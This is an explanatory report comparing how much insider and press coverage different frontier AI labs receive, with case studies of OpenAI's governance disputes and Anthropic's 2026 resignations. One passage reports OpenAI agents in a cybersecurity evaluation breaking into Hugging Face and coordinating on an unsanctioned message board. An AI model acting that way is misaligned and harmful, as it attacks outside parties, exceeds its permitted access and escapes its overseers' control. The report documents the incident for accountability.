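# Uneven media and insider coverage of frontier AI developers

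## The coverage gap and why it matters for comparing AI labs

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Outsiders know a great deal about how some labs behave internally and almost nothing about others. Newspapers have reported boardroom quarrels, shortened safety tests and the terms of exit contracts at OpenAI, but almost nothing comparable at Alibaba's AI team. The coverage gap is this difference in how much of each lab's internal conduct becomes public. It matters to anyone comparing how seriously labs take safety, because the usual evidence (resignations, leaks, lawsuits and press investigations) emerges at very different rates from one lab to the next.

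Five of the main labs are American. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes Claude and has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, as Fortune (2026) notes. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, develops AI in several units, whose best-known work is the Llama models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and has merged with his rocket company, SpaceX.

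The other three are Chinese. DeepSeek is a start-up that briefly rattled financial markets in January 2025 with a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost (AI Now Institute, 2025). The Qwen team builds models at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is among the Chinese start-ups that Johnston and Incera (2026) describe in *Generative AI Digest* as fast catching up with Western rivals in coding. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, already compares all eight.

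People comparing AI labs usually want to compare safety culture, meaning how an organisation's people and leaders treat safety in practice, including whether staff can raise concerns and be heard. Outsiders can grade the part of this that is written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the labs' written safety policies, includes an item for a strong "speak-up culture". One framework earned 25% on it because it let any employee raise concerns but guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. This is fair to score, but only people inside the company can tell whether an engineer who uses the policy still has a project to work on the following month.

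Comparisons of AI labs therefore rely heavily on insider accounts, meaning information about a lab's internal conduct that current or former staff provide, by name or anonymously, in the press, in court or in their own posts. Media coverage is a much broader category that includes everything published about a lab, even reports on product launches and share prices.

### How large the gap is

*Hype, hope or harm?*, a study by the media monitoring and analysis firm CARMA, draws on 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 "tier-one" outlets across 37 markets and a survey of 6,300 people in 19 markets. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of companies and Anthropic 4%, according to CARMA's summary of the results, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. The gap between chief executives was wider. Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27% and Amodei 4%.

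CARMA has a commercial interest in persuading companies that their share of the news is worth measuring. Its sample also averages only two articles per outlet per month, so the results depend heavily on how the firm chose them. Still, CARMA has no obvious reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, and a fair amount of error would not eliminate a fivefold difference.

Among products, ChatGPT featured in 36% of all coverage, followed by DeepSeek (19%), Gemini (11%) and Claude (4%). The press therefore mentioned DeepSeek nearly five times as often as Claude. CARMA connects DeepSeek that year with stories about government bans and geopolitical scrutiny, which a journalist can write without speaking to anyone who works there. Someone could have read all of those stories without learning whether a DeepSeek engineer has ever objected to a release.

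Coverage can also shift quickly for reasons that have little to do with life inside a lab. CARMA repeated the exercise for January to June 2026 with 6,006 articles from 45 markets. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) puts OpenAI at 21% and Anthropic at 17%, and attributes Anthropic's rise to its clashes with the US government over export controls and military AI.

The count of insider accounts is rougher. *Anonymous Sources*, a case list from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes sixteen safety-related disclosures by unnamed people between March 2025 and February 2026. The table compares each lab's number of cases with its share of company coverage in the first half of 2026. This comparison is loose because the periods overlap by only two months.

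| Lab | Share of company coverage | Anonymous safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21% | 7 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1% (Google: 16%) | 0 |
| xAI | 6% | 6 |
| Meta | 4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 2% | 0 |
| Alibaba (cloud division) | 2% | 0 |
| Z.ai | not among the 15 companies listed | 0 |

The case counts in the right-hand column need some care. AIWI's *Case Studies*, the overview page for the same list, gives OpenAI six cases and xAI five, each one fewer than the entries add up to. AIWI picked its published cases from more than 70 that it had found, and did not ask the companies to corroborate them. Some of the sources are also not insiders in the strict sense. Two of the xAI cases came from people in or around government, and the sources for the Anthropic case included Pentagon officials. A stricter count would still leave xAI with four cases to Google DeepMind's none,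 on well under half of Google's coverage, so press interest alone does not explain which companies have insider accounts.

### From an event to the public record

Suppose managers overrule a safety team that wants to delay a release. The public will learn of it only if someone inside knows what happened and is willing and free to tell, and someone publishes the story.

People can only report what they know, and outsiders seldom know what happens inside an AI lab. *Call on AI Companies*, an open appeal to the labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, points out that the work is so technical and secret that many risks are visible only to people with internal access. The pattern is similar in older industries. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, sampled 30 well-known whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020 and found that in at least 90%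 of them the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation at fault. Coverage of a company therefore depends partly on how widely it shares information internally. Thousands of employees may be able to describe a quarrel on a company-wide message channel, but only four people can describe a private one among four executives.

Insiders who speak out also risk retaliation. Employers retaliated in 57–67% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied (they give ranges where some facts are unknown), and 43–57% of the whistleblowers damaged their career prospects by speaking out. More than 40% feared retaliation. The interviews in *Call on AI Companies* suggest that staff at AI labs have similar worries. Many interviewees did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system, and one expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using it.

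People who do speak up often start within their organisation. According to *Call on AI Companies*, three-quarters of those who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to resolve the matter internally. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, compared with more than 80% of the last ones. This makes it hard to judge labs by their public scandals, because a lab that listens to the first complaint and fixes the problem gets little press coverage, and so does a lab where nobody dares to complain.

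Contracts and law affect how freely employees of AI developers can speak about their employers. Until the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company, or lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount that OpenAI apologised, and that current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. Private companies build most frontier models, and US whistleblower protections are generally weaker for private employees than for public ones, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

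An insider's account also has to be published. In most of the sixteen cases on the AIWI list, it reached the public mainly through the press, in outlets such as Reuters, the Financial Times and The Information. Ordinary AI reporting is no substitute for this work. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes coverage that tends to be led by industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. Even a large number of such articles may contain no insider accounts.

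What the press misses tends to be missing from other records too. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) point out in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* that many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, rest on newspaper articles. For their own study, they collected links to about 1.2 million English-language articles and narrowed these to 163,314 from suitable national news outlets. They could retrieve the text of only 42,853 of those, largely because of paywalls, sign-up walls and dead pages. Several of the outlets that break insider stories charge for access, so an automated count of the news may undercount the articles that matter most for comparing AI labs.

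Wrongdoing can take years to come to light. In the 19 cases Beri and Baker studied where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date known, it typically lasted about three years. A year without reports of wrongdoing at a lab is therefore weak evidence about what happened there that year.

### Reports, events and the disclosure chance

The disclosure chance is the probability that an internal event of a given kind becomes publicly known. It differs between kinds of event as well as between labs, since a co-founder's departure is hard to hide and an argument in a meeting is easy to hide. For any one kind, the basic relation is:

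**public reports = events × disclosure chance**

The relation holds on average if each report describes a separate, real event, so ten articles about one dispute count as one report.

Suppose two labs each have 20 serious safety disputes in a year. Each dispute has a 50% chance of becoming public at Lab A and a 5% chance at Lab B. On average, the public would hear of 10 disputes at Lab A and 1 at Lab B. Judged by that count, Lab A would look ten times worse, even though both labs had the same number of disputes.

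Moderate differences at each step can compound into a gap this large. An event becomes public only if someone knows about it, is willing to talk, is free to talk, and finds a publisher. If each condition holds 84% of the time, given the ones before it, about half of all events become public. If each holds 47% of the time, about one in twenty does.

Outsiders see only the number of reports, so they cannot tell whether a lab has more disputes or a higher chance of disclosure. They would also see ten reports against one if each dispute had a 50% chance of being disclosed at both labs and Lab A had 20 disputes to Lab B's 2. In that case, Lab A really would be ten times worse. But Lab B's single report could instead come from 100 disputes, each with a 1% chance of being disclosed.

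AIWI's anonymous survey on what stops people from speaking up will not show how likely disclosure is at each lab. It is open to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division, but AIWI has sensibly promised not to compare or rank the companies, so that nobody has a motive to flatter or punish an employer with their answers. The survey also does not cover the Chinese labs.

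Studies of past whistleblowers do not supply one either. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose disclosures became public, because failed reports and unreported wrongdoing often never do. They also found that at least 67% of their cases involved an organisation that had already had a whistleblower. Misconduct may persist at these organisations, or the first whistleblower may raise the chance of further disclosures by making it easier for others to speak. The published cases fit both explanations.

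A lab may have few public reports because it has few problems or because its disclosure chance is low. People who overlook the disclosure chance tend to take Lab B's single report as a sign of a calm, well-run company. Until a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about both Anthropic and OpenAI, most rebukes of this kind had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic had largely escaped them, according to Fortune. Anthropic's staff may have been content, or they may have been unhappy but kept their objections inside the company. The zeros in the table for Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have the same two possible explanations.

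Unequal disclosure is a good reason to doubt that Lab A is worse than Lab B, but it doesn't excuse Lab A's conduct in any of the ten reported disputes. All ten happened, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the reports as products of attention. The AIWI list includes an August 2025 Reuters story about an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to engage children in "sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it. The number of reporters who cover Meta has no bearing on whether the company approved those rules. Heavy attention does produce some weak or mistaken stories, and the way to deal with one is to show what is wrong with it.

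## OpenAI: how one company came to be so well documented

OpenAI became the best-documented AI lab in stages, most of which left more people free or obliged to talk. After its board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, the directors who lost their seats had less reason to protect the company. After the press exposed its exit contracts in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms that had kept former staff quiet. Then Elon Musk, a billionaire who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, took it to court, and several of the people involved had to testify under oath.

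### The board crisis and the 2024 resignations

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive after the company added a for-profit arm. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), from the technology newsletter Platformer, he returned five days later because the vast majority of employees threatened to quit, and most of the directors left. Outsiders learned that the board had stopped trusting Altman, but much less about why. That December the Washington Post reported that unnamed senior employees had complained to the board of psychological abuse.

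The resignations of 2024 shifted attention from Altman's character to safety. In May, Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist who had initially backed Altman's firing, left the company. Jan Leike followed. He had led the superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control, and he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was a named senior manager speaking from direct experience, but his criticism was general and hard for outsiders to check.

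In July, the Washington Post published a more specific story about GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had released two months earlier. The Sun Journal appears to have reprinted it. An unnamed employee told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. An unnamed representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, said that a week had been enough for the tests but conceded that the timing was tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In its account of its safety practices, OpenAI says that more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o's risks. Both accounts can be true, since a company can hire many outside testers and still rush its final checks.

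### Exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024 after its reporter read one. The agreements banned departing staff from criticising the company for life, and even from acknowledging that the ban existed. Staff stood to lose their vested (already earned) equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars for many of them. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The Information reported that whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the policy, which OpenAI has since removed.

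This disclosure changes how one should interpret the years before it. A researcher who surveyed the public statements of former OpenAI staff in 2023 would have found few complaints and might have concluded that people left on good terms, without knowing that some of them had signed these agreements.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that asked labs to let their staff speak about risks. They wanted four commitments:

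- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no threats to vested equity for it
- an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
- a culture in which staff may raise such concerns openly, including with the public
- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed

Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories came from OpenAI. Five were former employees who gave their names, and the other six, four current employees and two former ones, signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories came from Google DeepMind. One of them, Neel Nanda, was the only person to sign by name while still employed at either lab. One signature is little evidence about Google DeepMind, but the pattern at OpenAI fits the letter's complaint that staff feared retaliation.

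The letter revealed almost no new events. Platformer found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the paper that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. As Platformer points out, confidentiality agreements may explain why the signatories offered so little detail. But some may also have had no dramatic events to report and been worried mainly about the company's direction.

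OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed on the need for debate. It also set up an anonymous hotline for staff. A week earlier, it had announced a Safety and Security Committee, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* describes as including many existing board members.

### Books built on interviews

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on the largest body of interviews about the company. Hao counts more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. That is many more insiders than signed the letter, and someone writing a book has time to ask several people about the same meeting.

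Even so, a passage's reliability depends on its source. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, takes one example from Hao. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and went on to help found Anthropic, reportedly described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". This is the opinion of two people who now run a competitor, as others remember hearing it. The Amodeis may well be right, since they worked closely with Altman for years, but the passage is weaker evidence than a document or sworn testimony.

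### The Musk lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the company's charitable mission and profiting from it. The trial ran for three weeks in Oakland in April and May 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. Musk's side promised to appeal, and OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Because the jury decided only whether Musk had sued in time, the verdict did not settle whether his allegations were true.

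Much of the evidence about OpenAI came from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. Some of this material becomes public, and it can include information that most reporters could not get. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, contains sworn answers about a 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors before the firing. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Sutskever's lawyers had marked the deposition as highly confidential.

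Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, complained in recorded testimony of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described dishonesty and resistance to the board's oversight.

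Altman disputed all this under oath and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also reports that Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, saying he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. In the deposition, Sutskever called the board's process rushed and the board inexperienced. These statements don't retract what he wrote about Altman, but they complicate the account in which the company's staff overruled a careful board.

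The most direct testimony about safety work came from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything a person can.) According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Campbell told the court that OpenAI had grown more commercial and less focused on research, and that she left after it dissolved her team in late 2024. OpenAI offered the team other jobs, but she saw none in which she could continue the work. The site's courtroom report also says OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team at about that time, but in July The Verge had already described OpenAI's safety team as dissolved. The courtroom report may have the date wrong or may have confused two events.

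TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that, under cross-examination, Campbell also conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Although she had criticised OpenAI in detail as a witness for the plaintiff, she did not think it less safe than xAI, about which far fewer insiders have spoken.

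The trial also exposed people's interests. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that Brockman acknowledged his stake in the for-profit arm might be worth more than $20 billion. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyers used private texts and emails to portray Musk as power-hungry, including messages that seemed to show him trying to recruit OpenAI's staff while he sat on its board.

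Lawyers chose all of this material to win a dispute about a charity. They had no reason to give a balanced account of daily safety work, and the judge stopped Musk from testifying about AI catastrophe because it was outside the scope of the case. The trial record therefore contains much more about Altman's dealings with other executives in 2023 than about an ordinary safety engineer's experience in 2025.

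### What 2026 added

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. Beiermeister, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, called the accusation false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The published accounts do not show which side is right, so a count of retaliation cases should list this one as disputed.

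By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's job involved comparing what OpenAI did with what it told the public, a comparison few other critics could make from the inside.

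The public did not need an insider to learn about the biggest event of the year. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

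According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone to law enforcement. Because the victim was outside the company, the break-in would probably have become public even if OpenAI's staff had said nothing. But outsiders would have struggled to discover that the agents had been using the message board since 12 May, which OpenAI's researchers later revealed.

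The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". A court has yet to test the state's claim about the safeguards. If the case reaches discovery, it could make more internal documents public from OpenAI, which has already disclosed more than any other lab.

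### *The OpenAI Files* and the repeated counting of one source

By June 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, had enough material to publish *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a website that collects concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), mentions more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Both groups say they took no money or help from Musk, Anthropic, Google or any other competitor.

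The groups behind the OpenAI Files describe it in different ways. In The Verge's *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* (2025), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called it an "archival project" that lets readers draw their own conclusions. In the press release, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project accused OpenAI of putting lives at risk. Johnston's description is closer to the truth. Much of the material had already appeared in the press, as Nolan notes, and the compilers looked for concerns, so the site was never going to include much in OpenAI's favour. It's a good index, but adding it to a list of evidence about OpenAI would mostly repeat items already there.

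The site prints an outlet and a date beside its quotations, which makes them easy to trace. It quotes Murati as saying that she didn't feel comfortable about Altman "leading us to AGI", and Sutskever as saying that Altman should not have "the finger on the button". Both remarks come from Hao's May 2025 article in The Atlantic. Nolan repeated them in Fortune, crediting Hao, and Republic World (2025) put them in a numbered list of warnings from insiders. A careless count would find eight entries, two in each of four publications, although they all come from two people's remarks reported by one journalist. Republic World also printed a reworded version of Leike's post in quotation marks, so a search for duplicates might well have missed it.

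Murati and Sutskever are also less independent of each other than the list suggests. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. Toner testified that the board's move against Altman began partly with concerns that Sutskever brought to her, so some of what the directors knew must have originally come from Murati. The unnamed employees in the Washington Post's December 2023 story may be the same people. But the directors could judge for themselves whether Altman kept them informed.

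Another claim became stronger as people repeated it. OpenAI's deployment safety board reviews models before release. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a senior colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about that review for GPT-4 Turbo. In the deposition, Sutskever said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati, that he had not spoken to Kwon, and that he did not know whether the model had gone through the board.

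Murati then gave her own version under oath. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she said Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need the review. Musk's lawyer went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The lawyer asked David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume this was true, and Schizer said no board should accept such conduct.

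The memo, the lawyer and the expert all rely on Murati's account and the screenshots she supplied, so what look like four sources are one witness. Her evidence is serious because she took part in the conversation and swore to her account of it. It supports the charge that Altman misreported legal advice, but it does not establish that the model skipped its review.

The memo also contained a claim that Altman had lost his earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman. Sutskever told the lawyers that he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters, and that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

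Repetition sometimes brings new evidence. In 2024 Kokotajlo could say only that some employees believed Microsoft had released GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. In 2026 Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India, through Bing, before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. She added that the model posed no great risk and that her concern was the precedent. Campbell may have heard this from colleagues too, but the claim is much firmer now that a second named person has made it under oath and in more detail.

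The table sorts the main findings by the evidence for them, with the best supported first.

| Finding | Best evidence | Reply or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements put vested equity at risk | The agreement itself | OpenAI apologised and removed the terms |
| Sutskever urged the board to dismiss Altman | The memo and his sworn confirmation | He later backed Altman's return |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | METR's investigation and OpenAI's own disclosures | OpenAI disputes none of the basic facts given here |
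| Brockman's stake may exceed $20 billion | His admission in court | None |
| GPT-4o's testers had little time | Acknowledgement by an unnamed OpenAI representative | OpenAI denies cutting corners |
| GPT-4 reached Bing users in India before a safety review | Campbell's testimony | Microsoft denied an earlier version |
| Altman misreported legal advice about a review | Murati's testimony and screenshots | Altman rejects testimony that he was dishonest |
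| Staff planned the GPT-4o party before knowing it was safe | One unnamed employee | OpenAI denies cutting corners |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar conduct | Third-hand account in Sutskever's memo | Graham denies that it fired Altman |

Heavy coverage matters most towards the bottom of the table, where a single recollection can pass through enough articles to look like common knowledge.

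### OpenAI's whistleblowing policy

OpenAI's most substantial reform for people who want to speak up is its whistleblowing policy, which sets out how staff may report wrongdoing or danger and how the company protects them. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish such a policy. AIWI criticised the three-page document for relying heavily on the legal team, whose first duty is to the company. OpenAI replaced it with a thirteen-page policy in January 2026, and told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the criticism.

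OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, which includes failures to follow the company's safety framework and gaps in testing before a launch. Staff can report anonymously, and the compliance team can reply without learning who they are. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30. The policy forbids retaliation, and staff may go to a regulator or other public authority without telling OpenAI first.

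OpenAI has a weaker process for safety concerns than for misconduct. The compliance team checks whether the right people made a decision with enough information, and can refer the matter to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. An engineer who thinks well-informed managers made a reckless choice may learn only that the managers were entitled to make it.

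The policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct. According to an appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. OpenAI has partly met the letter's second request, for an anonymous channel, and has dropped the exit terms that prompted the first. It has not accepted that staff may take confidential safety information to the public when internal channels fail. Much of what outsiders know about the company came from people who did something close to that. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have also lobbied against laws that contain whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

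The nonprofit AIWI judged in a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), that OpenAI had met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations at least in part, including three of the five it considered critical. It still found no route of appeal, no clear sign that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate binds the company to more than the law already requires, and no figures on how the system for raising concerns performs. With such figures, outsiders could begin to see how often staff complain internally.

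AIWI nevertheless called the policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier lab. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. AIWI had earlier argued that labs which keep their policies private are unlikely to have stronger ones. That is a reasonable guess, but outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI's policy attracts detailed criticism partly because critics can read it. When AIWI campaigned for the other labs to publish their policies, one company, which The Information does not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

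## Anthropic: what changed when its own staff began to speak publicly

Before mid-2026, Anthropic's staff had publicly said very little against the company. By the end of November, one researcher had resigned with a warning that drew more than 100 million views, and senior colleagues had agreed with much of it. Federal regulators wanted executives to testify, and reporters had interviewed more than a dozen people about the company's culture. Anthropic's conduct may have worsened in 2026, outsiders may have seen more of it, or both. Comparing Anthropic with its earlier self is a good way to find out, because the company differs far less from what it was in 2024 than from a company such as Alibaba.

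### The record before 2026

Anthropic's best-documented lapse was a milder version of OpenAI's exit agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some contracts outside the US. He said the company had never tied these terms to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed was free to say that they had, though some agreements had been "unclear" about this.

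Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied under McCandlish's post that the agreements were perfectly clear and forbade people from ever mentioning that they existed. McCandlish answered that people could now say they had signed, even if a confidentiality term had previously prevented it, which more or less concedes Habryka's point. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique of Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company backed down only after the public criticism of OpenAI. The dates fit, since Anthropic began removing the terms within weeks of Vox's story. As at OpenAI, some of the people who had left without public comment before then had promised not to speak.

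Little new came out over the next year and a half. In its late-2025 notes on whistleblowing, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed no publicly known whistleblower or retaliation cases at Anthropic or OpenAI since that summer.

In December 2025 Anthropic published only the part of its whistleblowing policy that covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. Staff can report anonymously through an outside service. Reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive.

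AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with being the first lab to publish a whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is slightly generous, since California had passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers that September with Anthropic's support, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts. AIWI also welcomed Anthropic's promise to monitor how well the policy works.

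### Two resignations seven months apart

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a public letter. Gizmodo reported that Sharma wrote "the world is in peril" from interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. Sharma also described how hard it was to let stated values govern actions, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning*. Sharma was well placed to judge this, but named no decision that an outsider could check.

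Jacob Coxon was much blunter when resigning on 7 September. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Coxon's charge that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. Coxon said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

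Several people who still worked at Anthropic then backed Coxon by name. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were more worried. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

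These statements are good evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believe, but much weaker evidence of misconduct. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too.

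A count of AI incidents and hazards can easily obscure the difference between a warning and an event. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of both, records Coxon's resignation. A lab whose staff speak freely about the future can therefore collect entries without anything having gone wrong at the time.

### Regulators and reporters arrive

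The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had opened an investigation over the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) quotes no allegation against them in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. An FTC spokesperson told her that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies.

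Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. The company has an obvious interest in describing the investigation as disproportionate, though Curi thought the FTC's focus on Anthropic appeared to support the warning. Either way, a demand for testimony does not establish wrongdoing. The FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case.

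In November, the month Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Washington Post published a long report on its culture. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces much of it. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, including several current and former employees. One who had left that year described a pervasive belief that Anthropic was acting responsibly by acquiring more power, because it would use that power responsibly. This person and others asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation from the company. Two months earlier, Hubinger and Marks had put their names to statements about human extinction, so staff seem to feel freer to criticise the industry's direction than Anthropic's opinion of itself.

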